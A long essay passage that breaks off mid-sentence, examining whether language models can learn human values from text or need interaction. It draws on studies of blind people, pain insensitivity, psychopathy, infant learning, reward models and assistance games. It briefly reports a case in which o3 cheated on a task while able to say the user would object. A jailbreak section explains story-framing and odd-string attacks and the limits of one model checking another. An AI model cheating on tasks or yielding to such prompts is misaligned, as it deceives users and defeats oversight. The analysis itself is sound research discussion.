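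Understanding values probably involves both sorts of knowledge. A learner can work out from general reasons that unequal pay for the same work is unfair, much as a blind person works out that a children's book is colourful. But a learner can't work out from general reasons that a particular founder would rather hear criticism by email than in front of her husband. As with the polar bear's colour, a system that has neither heard about that preference nor seen any sign of it can only guess.

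The blind people in these experiments lack one sense, but they can touch things and have spent their lives asking questions and hearing the answers. Touch seems to matter. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people used fewer gestures than sighted people to represent animals and objects too large to handle, but about as many for objects that people can pick up. These experiments are good evidence that a person can understand a concept without the sense most closely tied to it, but much weaker evidence about a learner with no senses. They also do not test whether a learner can do without contact with people.

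### Other people's pain

In *Is pain the price of empathy* (2006), Danziger, Prkachin and Willer studied twelve people born unable to feel pain. The patients did not wince or pull away from pinpricks, strong pressure or extreme heat and cold anywhere on the body, according to Neurocritic's blog post about the study, *Misery and Empathy* (2006).

When the researchers described painful events in words, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, the patients' ratings of how much pain other people would feel did not differ from those of a comparison group. The patients were also about as likely to recognise pain in facial expressions. But when they watched video clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a bar, with the injured person's face hidden and no audible cries, they gave lower and more variable pain ratings than the comparison group and reacted with less distress.

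So the patients knew what hurts, but they sometimes underestimated pain that nobody had described or expressed. This fits the argument that practical experience helps people notice what matters in a situation, even where a description would teach them just as well. Patients with more emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings, but empathy made no such difference in the comparison group. In 2009, Danziger and two colleagues scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 controls. The more empathetic patients showed more activity in regions involved in taking another person's perspective. According to a BPS summary, the team suggested that patients may use this ability to make up for being unable to simulate the pain itself.

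A language model usually learns about a person's troubles from words, which was one of the conditions these patients found easy. But the founder who mentions her husband's lost job in the middle of a message about suppliers describes an event but not her distress. If the comparison holds, a system without any experience of hardship is most likely to go wrong when the distress is left unstated.

The study shows that someone can judge physical pain fairly well without having felt it, but the comparison with AI systems is loose. These patients could draw on other kinds of suffering, such as loneliness, fear or humiliation, and they grew up around others who cried when they fell over.

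### Knowing a rule and caring about it

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes a lack of empathy and guilt. People with these traits have usually had the same opportunities as anyone else to learn which acts are wrong, so studying them can test whether someone can know values without caring about them.

The best-known test comes from research on children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains that an experimenter describes a child hitting another child, or wearing pyjamas to school, and asks whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. By the age of four, most children say that hitting would still be wrong but wearing pyjamas would be fine. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave a version of the test to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders. The psychopathic offenders did not distinguish moral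 rules from conventional ones, and some philosophers concluded that these offenders did not really have moral concepts.

However, as Neil Levy points out in *Psychopaths and blame*, the offenders tended to say that breaking any rule was wrong, whoever allowed it. Someone who saw morality as mere convention should have made the opposite mistake. Blair considered one possible explanation, that offenders hoping for release condemned everything to appear reformed.

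In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs* (2012), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues designed a version of the test in which calling every act a moral wrong would guarantee a poor score. They told 109 offenders in advance that half of the acts on the list belonged in each category. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the acts, but some individual psychopathic traits did, and so did IQ.

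Other tests give similar results. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual choices in dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, and at 0.10 with less mature moral reasoning. Squaring these correlations shows that psychopathy accounts for under 3% of the variation between people on each measure. Even the larger correlation may not reflect poor understanding, because the "unusual" choice was to save the greater number, which many philosophers defend.

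Psychopathic people seem to know somewhat less than others about moral standards, as well as caring less about them. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which some participants judged whether they personally found an act acceptable and others judged whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. Philosophers also dispute whether the test with the pyjamas identifies moral judgements at all. Still, psychopathic people differ from others much less in what they know than in how they act, which makes it more plausible that a model like o3 can recognise cheating and cheat anyway.

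Contact with people evidently did not close that gap. The offenders in these studies had gone to prison for what they did, after decades among people who objected to it. Perhaps they lacked something that lets most people learn from such reactions. If so, developers cannot assume that more human feedback will make a system care about the people who give it.

### A live partner and a recording

Infants under six months can tell apart many speech sounds from languages they have never heard, but they lose much of this ability by their first birthday. In 2003, Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu tested whether contact with a foreign speaker could reverse the loss. Sixteen American infants, about nine months old, attended twelve 25-minute sessions in which Mandarin speakers read to and played with them. Afterwards they could distinguish a pair of Mandarin sounds better than infants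 who had attended similar sessions in English, and about as well as infants in Taiwan. Other American infants received the Mandarin sessions as video or sound recordings. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* reports that the recordings did not restore the ability.

The experiment shows that hearing the sounds was not enough, but a live speaker differs from a video in that she responds to the infant, is physically present, and is probably more interesting. Infants can learn some things without a live partner. The same article describes infants who regained sensitivity to differences between faces of another race after watching videos every day for three weeks. Other infants regained sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms by listening to a CD at home, while their parents deliberately avoided drawing attention to it.

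Kuhl's explanation is that infants' language learning depends on a social partner. *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond* describes the partner as directing the infant's attention, keeping the infant alert and supplying the right information at the right time. Later experiments tried to separate these contributions.

*Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes an experiment that changed only the timing of mothers' speech to their nine-month-olds. Some infants heard their mothers respond as soon as they babbled, while others heard responses that were out of step with their babbling. Only the first group began to include patterns from their mothers' speech in their own babbling. Both groups heard their mothers' speech, so the difference came from whether it was a response to their babbling.

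A video call offers another way, since it keeps the responsiveness but removes the physical presence. Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff used this idea in 2014 to teach made-up verbs to 36 children aged 24 to 30 months. *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes the method. An adult performed a turning action, for example, and said, "I'm meeping this toy." Some children met her in person, some talked to her by video chat, and the rest watched a recording of her video chat with another child. Each child then saw two actions side by side and was asked which one was "meeping". The children learned the verbs in person and by video chat, but not from the recording.

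Video chat worked, so the screen cannot explain why the recording failed. The adult in the recording was also friendly and responsive, but to someone else. Psychologists call this a yoked control, in which one learner receives exactly what another learner's behaviour produced. The second model in the fair comparison would also be a yoked control, because it trains on transcripts of the first model's conversations.

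Mere company may also help a little. In a 2018 study by Sarah Roseberry Lytle, Kuhl and Adrián García-Sierra, infants could start short Mandarin videos by touching a screen. Brain responses showed better learning in infants who did this alongside another baby than in infants who did it alone. The other baby knew no Mandarin, so it was presumably not teaching anything, and the most likely explanation is that company kept the infants more alert.

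Richard Held and Alan Hein ran the classic yoked experiment on kittens in 1963. They raised ten pairs of kittens mostly in the dark and gave them three hours a day in a small striped carousel. One kitten walked around in a harness, and its movements turned the carousel and carried the other kitten, which sat in a basket that kept its legs off the floor. The two kittens therefore saw nearly the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw. When Held and Hein placed the kittens on a bridge between a shallow drop and what looked like a deep one, the walkers reliably stepped down on the shallow side, while the passengers chose each side about equally often. The passengers also failed to stretch out their paws when a surface came near. After two days of moving freely in a lighted room, the passengers behaved normally.

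The kittens carried in the basket may have learned less because they were bored, though most people take the experiment to show that a kitten has to act in order to learn how to use its eyes. In the 1980s, Richard Walk and colleagues found that kittens that could not walk about but had toy cars to watch developed much better depth perception than expected from the basket experiment, which suggests that attention can partly replace action.

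The passenger kittens and the toddlers with the recording also lacked information. A passenger saw the stripes move but had no access to the walking kitten's intention to turn left. The toddlers heard the adult reply to a child whose side of the conversation was missing. A model trained on transcripts would have both sides of the conversation, so the kittens' and toddlers' failures do not show that it would fail.

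### Rules from a single action

Children sometimes need very little contact to learn a rule, and may not need anyone to teach it. Marco Schmidt, Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello (2011) had three-year-olds watch an adult do something unfamiliar with an object. The adult never said it should be done that way, but acted either as though it were a familiar routine or as though she were making it up on the spot. A puppet then used the object differently. When the adult had treated the action as familiar, children tended to protest that the puppet was doing it wrong, regardless of whether she had behaved like a teacher.

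In 2016, Schmidt, Tomasello and two colleagues found that three-year-olds would infer a rule from an adult's single action, even when the adult had given no sign that one existed, and would then enforce it on others. The children in these experiments learned only by observing, without instruction or correction. This is evidence against the view that a learner has to take part in a practice, or suffer consequences for breaking its rules, before it can learn them.

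The children's rules were also wrong, since the adult was not following any. A child who concludes too much from one example needs some way to discover the mistake, and other people's reactions are an obvious one. Watching may be enough to acquire a rule, with contact then helping the learner drop rules that nobody else accepts. The experiments did not follow the children long enough to test this.

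A single action can teach a child so much only because the child already expects people to follow rules. Psychologists disagree about where this expectation comes from. Elliot Turiel, who developed the test with the pyjamas, thinks children build their moral ideas from experience, for example by seeing that hitting a child hurts them. Others think the expectation is partly innate. A language model does not inherit this expectation, but it may learn something similar from text in which people constantly tell one another what they should have done.

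### Differences between children and language models

The infants in Kuhl's experiment heard five hours of Mandarin, and recordings may have failed them only because that gave them so little to learn from. One case counts against this. *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning* mentions hearing children whose deaf parents tried and failed to teach them spoken English through television. But even a child who watches television all day hears a tiny amount compared with a large language model's training data. A child may hear something like a hundred million words by early adolescence, while developers train these models on trillions.

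Language models became fluent by predicting recorded text, with no partner to answer them, so learning to use a language well does not always require a live partner. The children's need for one must come partly from their own limits. An infant's attention wanders, and a good partner brings it back. A model in pretraining doesn't need this help because it learns from every passage, interesting or not.

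A live partner can also respond to what a particular learner does, which could help a model. A mother who answers her infant's babbling responds to the sound it has just made. Likewise, a user who objects to a model's advice is responding to that model's own mistake, which may never appear in recordings of other learners.

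## What models pick up about values from text alone

Language models learned to write by predicting recorded text, and they may have learned about values in the same way. This is hard to check because nearly all models in use have also learned from human feedback. GPT-3.5, for example, was trained without images, but OpenAI also trained it on human ratings. The best evidence of what models learn from text alone comes from base models, which have only been pretrained. Tests of finished assistants give less direct evidence, but they can reveal gaps that neither text nor feedback has filled.

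### Rating words and listing what comes to mind

Psychologists have asked thousands of people to rate English words. Some ratings measure how good, exciting or easy to picture a thing is, and others measure how much people experience it through each sense or through moving parts of the body. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models the same questions about some 4,442 words. When they asked about the senses and movement, a model kept replying that it had no body, so they asked instead what "human beings" experience.

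GPT-3.5's ratings of how good or bad things are correlated with the human average at 0.90, and GPT-4's at 0.93. The models did worse on the senses and generally worst on movement. Xu and colleagues also checked whether a model's ratings agreed with an individual person's less than another person's would. They found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on properties such as goodness and excitement, 4 of 24 on the senses, and 2 of 20 on movement. They doubt that human feedback explains the models' successes, though they could not separate its effect from that of the text.

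So text seems to cover most value words well. But a model could correctly rate both "toothache" and "treachery" as bad without distinguishing what is wrong from what is merely unpleasant.

The grounding argument predicted that models would have more trouble with "cruel" than with "fair", because cruelty involves suffering. The closest property in these data is how much people experience something as a sensation inside the body. On this property, GPT-3.5 agreed with people much less than they agreed with one another, while GPT-4, which had also trained on images, came close to the human level. GPT-4 presumably improved for some reason other than the images, so its improvement doesn't clearly support the argument. Google's Gemini had also trained on images, yet it fell further short of the human level than Google's PaLM, which had not. It is also not obvious how pictures would teach a model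 what a stomach ache is like.

People's reports may fill the gap. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* mentions a later study in which training models on some of the human ratings substantively improved their judgements about the senses and movement. *Large Language Models Without Grounding* (2026) proposes this as an alternative to training on images and sound, which takes far more data and computing power. If it works, the original text lacked enough of these reports, and models could learn from more of them without a body or a live exchange.

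*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both with and without telling them which property to think about. In the rating task, which named the property, the models judged how strongly 751 nouns relate to 14 properties, including emotion and morality. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76 on average. Because people don't fully agree with one another, the highest correlation one could expect was about 0.89.

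In the other task, the models received an abstract noun and wrote down the first four properties or situations that came to mind. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, inner states and emotions, social life, and verbal association. They compared the mix of categories for each word with the mix in people's answers. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, against an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. Larger models did better on the rating task but not on this one.

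The people in this experiment answered about German words and the models about English translations, but a second experiment with different words and categories gave much the same result (0.33 against 0.91). The pattern fits the argument from practice, according to which models should judge well when told what matters and badly when they have to notice it. It also resembles Zhu and Lazar's finding that models could list moral considerations that they left out of their advice. But the listing task measures what comes to mind first, which doesn't establish that a model would overlook someone's feelings when giving advice. A judge who hears "justice" and thinks of "court" and "law" may still be fair. Chlapanis and colleagues believe that more text will not close the gap, since larger models do no better. That inference is reasonable, but they did not test other kinds of training.

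### A scale for pleasantness inside a model

A model may contain information about values that it does not produce when asked. Researchers can look for this information in embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts passages of text. Passages with similar content get similar lists. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The best-known result of this kind used an OpenAI model whose embeddings had 1,536 dimensions.

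Suppose a researcher converts thousands of short scenarios into points. Principal component analysis finds the leading principal component, the straight line along which the points are most spread out. Each scenario's position on that line is a single number. The method takes no account of meaning, so the line might reflect the scenarios' length or topic.

Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, asked whether it reflected pleasantness. They used pairs of scenarios that people had ranked. In one pair, somebody eats an apple that turns out to be sour, which is more pleasant than eating a laundry-detergent pod that turns out to be sour. If u(S) is the position of scenario S on the line, the method predicts that S is more pleasant than T when

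u(S) − u(T) > c.

The method uses human rankings only to decide which end of the line counts as pleasant and to set the threshold c. Everything else comes from the model. With this one number per scenario, the method ranked 73.9% of new pairs correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. BERT-large, an older language model, had reached 74.6% after training on all of the roughly 14,000 ranked pairs.

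The result is less surprising given that the scenarios were chosen to differ in pleasantness, which made pleasantness likely to be one of the main ways in which the points differed. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is itself a form of human guidance. The 73.9% was also unusually high among the many combinations of models and wordings. Accuracy rose to 81.84% with 300 components instead of one, but the human rankings were then used to set a weight for each component, so the result depended much more on them.

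Even a perfect scale of this kind would measure only how pleasant something is for a typical American, because the people who wrote and ranked the scenarios had to take that perspective. "My adviser loved my business plan" would presumably rank well above "My adviser told me that my figures were unsupported", so an assistant that used the scale as its goal would flatter the founder.

### Drawing out moral judgements without teaching them

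Base models often answer moral questions badly. In Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B did only slightly better than chance on one test. But a base model's job is to continue text, and it may know more about right and wrong than it shows when someone simply asks. Alizadeh and colleagues tried to draw this knowledge out without telling the model any of the answers. They applied an existing method, Internal Coherence Maximization, to four base models:

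1. Take a set of claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and label a few of them true or false at random.
2. Choose another claim, or return to one with a label, and propose a label for it.
3. Resolve any contradictions, such as one label for "A is better than B" and the same label for "B is better than A".
4. Calculate how coherent the whole set now is. Keep the change if the score rises, and occasionally even if it falls, so that the search does not get stuck.
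5. Repeat.

The main part of the score is

Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims),

where xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, and P is the probability that the base model gives to that label. The score is high when the model could have predicted each label from all the others. Contradictions lower it. At no point does anyone tell the model which labels are right.

The labels from all four models nevertheless agreed with human judgements at least 81% of the time on a collection of everyday moral claims, which was better than chatbot versions of the same models did. Alizadeh and colleagues found that training the models on these labels worked about as well as training them on human ones. On simple descriptions of everyday conduct, such as feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat, Mistral-7B's score rose from 67% to 96%.

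The method added no information about morality, so the improvement must have come from something the base models already had. This is fairly strong evidence that text alone can teach a model to predict common moral verdicts. The weakest results came on questions about which of two events is more pleasant, where Mistral-7B rose only from 49% to 60%. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that weighing consequences is hard for models, but the questions look more like matters of taste. In one question, the choice is between a little brother giggling through a game of hide and seek and the game tiring him out enough to nap without whining.

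A model's labels can be coherent without reflecting moral judgement. If it labelled every rude-sounding claim false, those labels would also predict one another well. Critics of earlier methods raised a similar objection. Agreement with human judgements makes this less likely here, but the model could still be using a rule of thumb that usually gives the same answers as people do.

The improvement on human rights is harder to interpret. The test combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people. Base models gave the wrong answer about 12% of the time, chatbots 10%, and the coherence method 4%. But half of the statements make claims about how the world is, rather than how it should be. The answer key apparently counts it as an error to agree that people from North Korea "are arbitrarily arrested, detained, or exiled", so a model could be marked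 wrong for an accurate answer. All the models made fewer errors on the statements about how the world should be.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Memorization may also explain part of the 96%. The moral test that contains the dog question has been public for years, and its longer cases come from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. A model's pretraining data could have included both the descriptions and the votes. Alizadeh and colleagues don't report checking for this.

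Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Value Understanding in Language Models Through Discriminator-Critique Gap*, tried to separate "know what" from "know why" by asking models for reasons. For each of about a hundred questions, GPT-4 wrote ten answers expressing different values and explained which value each answer expressed and why. The model being tested then answered the question itself, picked the GPT-4 answer closest to its own in values, and explained the choice. GPT-4 judged how well the two answers matched ("know what") and how well the model's explanation matched GPT-4's ("know why").

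Larger models did better on the first measure, while all five models did well on the second. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that models can give plausible reasons without understanding the values behind their answers. However, GPT-4 was one of the five models tested, and it also wrote the answer key and marked the answers. High marks for explanations might mean only that the models' explanations resembled GPT-4's. The experiment used an earlier generation of models, but it is still a mistake to treat a good explanation as proof that a model had a good reason for its answer.

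Changing one detail at a time, as with the spouse and the surprise party, is a better check. The test with the dog question partly does this by including altered versions of cases, but those are now public too. Correct answers to newly invented cases are better evidence than a score of 96% on old ones.

### Leanings that survive human feedback

Models also pick up leanings from text, and these can persist through later training on people's preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built from language models in Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma family. They had each reward model score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had found that a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based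 one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

More broadly, across 27 positively worded questions, the Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and ability, while the Gemma-based models gave them to words about relationships. When the questions asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed.

To trace where this came from, Christian and colleagues compared the underlying language models. They used a mathematical property of RLHF: if training turns one model into another, the reward for an answer can be worked out from how much more likely the answer has become. So they could treat Llama as though somebody had made it by training Gemma, and ask what that person must have been rewarding. For a word with probability p in Gemma and q in Llama, they calculated

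½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

A word with a probability of 10% in Gemma and 40% in Llama scores about 0.35. A word that neither model would ever use scores close to zero, which keeps rare words from dominating the list. "Freedom" had the highest score in the entire shared vocabulary, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. A simpler comparison of word probabilities showed the same leaning towards achievement or relationships in versions of the models that had only been pretrained.

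Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same settings and preferences for both. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing, but it largely disappeared when they used roughly 100,000 preferences or more. It did not disappear for a third family, Qwen. A large gap also remained in two reward models by other developers after more than 630,000 preferences, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve more of the original model.

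One explanation is that ordinary preferences contain little information about broad values. A rater who chooses the clearer of two recipes has not indicated whether freedom matters more than love, so the model keeps its original leaning. If so, feedback corrects a model's values only where people's choices depend on them. Learning from interaction could then leave many of a model's leanings unchanged, including some that no user would endorse.

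People differ in how much they value freedom, and a model that prefers "Freedom" in one-word answers is not making a moral error. Giving a one-word answer is also very different from advising someone about resigning, so the preference may not carry over. But if it does, a founder choosing between independence and time with her husband might get different advice depending on which base model a company started with.

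### Whose values the text contains

The same problem appears with cultures. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* reports that when researchers asked an early base version of GPT-3 to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from different cultures, the summaries often changed the values in the originals. For example, the model described Australia's firearm policy as a threat to liberty. A good summary would report what Australians were trying to achieve, whatever the summariser thought of it. The model had very little training from human feedback, so the distortion most likely came from its training text.

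Later models have had far more feedback, but they are not obviously more representative. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey participants. They asked each model 150,000 questions and placed models and people on the same ten scales, including security, tradition and achievement. The models clustered near or beyond the edge of the human range. Most were further from the closest country than any two countries were from each other.

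That seems to contradict the close match with the human average that Huang and colleagues found, but part of the distance may come from the questions. Huang and colleagues gave a small group of Americans the same dilemmas as the models, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared people's survey answers with models' responses to specially written scenarios. Zhang and colleagues also report that about half of a set of 21 models varied less in their answers than any national population, though one person who took a survey thousands of times would probably vary less than a country too. This narrow range of answers matters mainly because millions of people from different countries consult the same few models.

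Zhang and colleagues blame post-training, in which companies aim for a stable, agreeable assistant. If they are right, the training text contained a wider range of values than the finished assistant expresses, and a suitable prompt might bring some of them back. They found that changing the prompt shifted some of the ten values, while others shifted only with further training. A note in an assistant's memory might therefore adapt it to some of a user's priorities, but not all.

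### What a model's knowledge of values proves

In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that results like these should make people less worried about AI. He was arguing against the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers had long warned that human values are too complicated to write down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, illustrated the problem with a wish to get your mother out of a burning building. A genie that took the wish literally could throw her out of the building. You also want her alive and unburned, and the list of conditions you forgot to mention has no obvious end.

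Barnett grants that MIRI never doubted that a very advanced AI would understand people. His claim is about the separate task of getting something people can consult to learn how good any outcome is. An AI might understand values perfectly and still be no use for this, since it could lie or keep quiet. Barnett thinks GPT-4 was already close to doing the job about as well as an ordinary person. Someone could describe the burning building to it, ask whether throwing the mother out was a good outcome, and get a sensible answer. He thinks MIRI had expected both this task and getting an AI to care about the answer to be hard.

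Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a person would "thumbs-up or thumbs-down". He distinguished predicting people's preferences from giving an AI preferences of its own. He said the complexity of values makes the second task harder, because there is a great deal to get right and a small error could be disastrous.

Others in the discussion disputed how useful Barnett's consultable judge would be. One sceptic argued that a short program could also telephone a stranger and ask what is good, and that nobody thinks this solves the problem. Barnett's supporters answered that a stranger would be slow and wouldn't know the situation, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. This reply addresses the complaint about speed but doesn't explain why the system would act on what the judge said.

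The tests of text-trained models support Barnett on familiar cases. A model can say what most people would think of an everyday action, even though no one taught it the answers. The tests offer less support for his larger hope, because a powerful system would not encounter a random selection of everyday actions. It would search for whatever the judge rated most highly, which would tend to turn up the judge's mistakes. A judge that was right about 96% of ordinary cases could be wrong about nearly all the cases found by that search. Vojta Kovarik, another participant, thinks that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the difficulty is getting powerful ones to do so reliably when they are under much more pressure to achieve something.

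Another participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without sharing them. Conversation alone can't settle this, since either kind of system could give the same answers. It helps to look at what a system does when a value conflicts with another goal it has learned. In METR's case, o3 cheated even though it could say that the user would object. This supports Yudkowsky's distinction, but it doesn't show that models never act on what they know about values.

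### Jailbreaks

Critics of optimism about models' values also point to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. A user might present the request as part of a story or add a string of odd characters found by an automated search. Critics argue that a system that had internalised a value would not drop it because of the wording of a prompt. They conclude that no model has internalised its values, since people can jailbreak every language model.

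A successful jailbreak does not by itself show that a model lacks values. If a swindler pretends to be a doctor and gets an honest nurse to hand over a patient's records, we conclude that he deceived her, not that she never cared about privacy. Jailbreaks that rely on a false story are often like this. Jailbreaks that use odd strings of characters are better evidence that a model lacks values, because nonsense syllables would not make the nurse stop caring about privacy. They suggest that a model's good conduct depends on features of its input that have nothing to do with values.

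A successful jailbreak reveals much less about what a model knows than about how it acts. A person can describe the morals of a society she detests, and someone else could use her description to work out what would offend its members. Similarly, a model that gives in to a jailbreak may still be able to say that the request was harmful. Some people therefore propose using one model's knowledge to check another's actions, even if neither has internalised any values. This could work against ordinary mistakes, but it is weaker against a determined attacker, because the checking model also reads text and may be open to the same tricks.

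Resistance to jailbreaks also comes in degrees, so it makes more sense to ask how much effort an attack takes than whether one exists. Kovarik says he would become more optimistic if developers could, without relying on separate filters, make models impossible to jailbreak. A filter can stop a harmful answer from reaching the user while leaving the model just as willing to write it.

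## What formal models say interaction can and cannot reveal

Researchers can use mathematical models to ask how much the founder with the weak business plan could reveal to her assistant through her words and actions if the assistant had unlimited data and never miscalculated. Some results favour interaction, while others identify errors that no amount of interaction would correct.

### A game in which one player knows the goal

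Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, works out which goals would make a person's recorded behaviour sensible. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argued in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such records are a poor way to teach a robot. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible while a robot watches will not show it where she keeps the spare coffee, or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. She would have to interrupt her work to teach it, and the robot would have to ask questions, such as what the button with the steam symbol is for.

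They proposed a model that researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world and both receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the person's and the machine's actions, and θ stands for what the person cares about. The person knows θ. The machine starts only with a probability for each possible θ, and updates these probabilities as it sees her act. Since the machine scores well only if she does, it has a reason to find out what she wants, and she has a reason to help it.

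In their worked example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, and the values add. She first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. If θ is 0.49, she very slightly prefers staples, and if she were acting alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that saw this would learn which item she prefers but not how slight the preference is, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Under the best joint strategy, she does this whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55).

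A recording of her working alone would not show how slight her preference is, because she has no reason to make a paperclip when she is alone. Questions also produce evidence that would not otherwise exist. If the assistant asks the founder how long her family could manage without her salary, her answer may change its advice, and a thousand of her old emails might not contain that information.

Corrections can be just as informative. Early assistance games had around ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons, but *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) increased the number of possible goals to about 10^400. In its example from the building game Minecraft, a user breaks a single block, and the assistant learns from this correction alone how high she wants the wall.

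A fair comparison would train one copy of a model through interaction and another on the transcripts. Both would see the same questions, answers and corrections, and the second copy would lose only the chance to choose questions that fill its own gaps.

However, the model assumes that the person knows her own goal and keeps track of what the machine currently believes. Her best action depends on those beliefs, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes explicit. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) drops the assumption that she knows her goal and studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone who has never tasted durian. In its simulations, a machine that correctly modelled the person's learning helped, but one that assumed she already knew her preferences could be worse than no help. The founder may likewise not know how much risk she can tolerate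 until she has taken some.

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) also point out, in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, that when a machine serves several people, someone who disagrees with the others may misrepresent her preferences to pull the machine her way, and that impossibility theorems about voting apply here too. The problem would arise for any system whose weights change for all its users at once. Computation is another limit. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for repeated games that approach 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best joint strategy, and proves that doing better is computationally intractable.

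Lawrence Chan, who worked on the durian problem as a student, thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models (*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*). The industry settled on RLHF, a much cruder method that has no person acting alongside the system and doesn't account for people's uncertainty about their own preferences.

### One behaviour, many explanations

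A standard assistance game also assumes that the person acts sensibly, given her goal. Real people procrastinate, lose their tempers and enjoy flattery. A learner therefore has to work out both what someone values and how those values lead to her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a learner cannot separate the two from behaviour alone.

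They write R for a person's values and p for her "planner", the process, biases included, that turns values into behaviour π. The learner can check only whether p(R) = π. Any values at all will pass this test with a suitable planner, if only one that ignores the values and produces π regardless. So if the founder reliably rates praise above candour, all of these explanations fit:

1. She values praise and rates accordingly.
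2. She values candour, but the pleasure of the moment sways her ratings.
3. She hates praise and always rates the opposite of what she wants.
4. She values nothing and rates this way out of habit.

When many explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both the values and the planner. Any such program can also generate the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Defining someone who wants exactly what she does takes only a little more code than that, so the first explanation is about as simple as possible. The third needs hardly any more code, because it only reverses two signs.

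The second explanation is probably longer, because it has to include the details of her biases. In one well-known experiment, irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human values and biases would have to include facts like that. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the second explanation is longer, and do not claim a proof. But even without this argument, preferring simpler explanations cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

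Interaction alone does not avoid this result, because the proof already assumes the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, including how they would answer any question. If the assistant asks the founder whether she wants candour, her "yes" is one more piece of behaviour, and she might say it because it sounds mature. Interaction can reveal her behaviour faster, and in situations that no record covers, but the learner still needs some assumption about how behaviour relates to values.

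People evidently share such assumptions, since they often agree about who was greedy and who merely made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. A language model could plausibly pick them up from text, which is full of people explaining one another's motives and errors. If so, it could learn the usual ways of interpreting people from text, then learn what a particular person values through interaction. But those ways of interpreting people differ between cultures, and people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

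Interaction can also mislead a learner that makes an incorrect assumption. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) cites a finding that biased behaviour can reveal more about a person's goals than unbiased behaviour, but that a learner with the wrong model of the biases infers the goals badly. The paper's method estimates goals and biases together while advising the person. According to Chan, psychologists avoid this difficulty more simply by assuming, for example, that what people choose after time to reflect is what they really prefer, an assumption that makes a large difference for the business plan.

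### Ten thousand ratings

Imagine users who on reflection all want candour. In the moment, they approve a flattering review of their business plan 60% of the time and a candid one 50% of the time. If the assistant collects n ratings of each, the standard error of the gap, which is roughly how far chance will tend to move it, is

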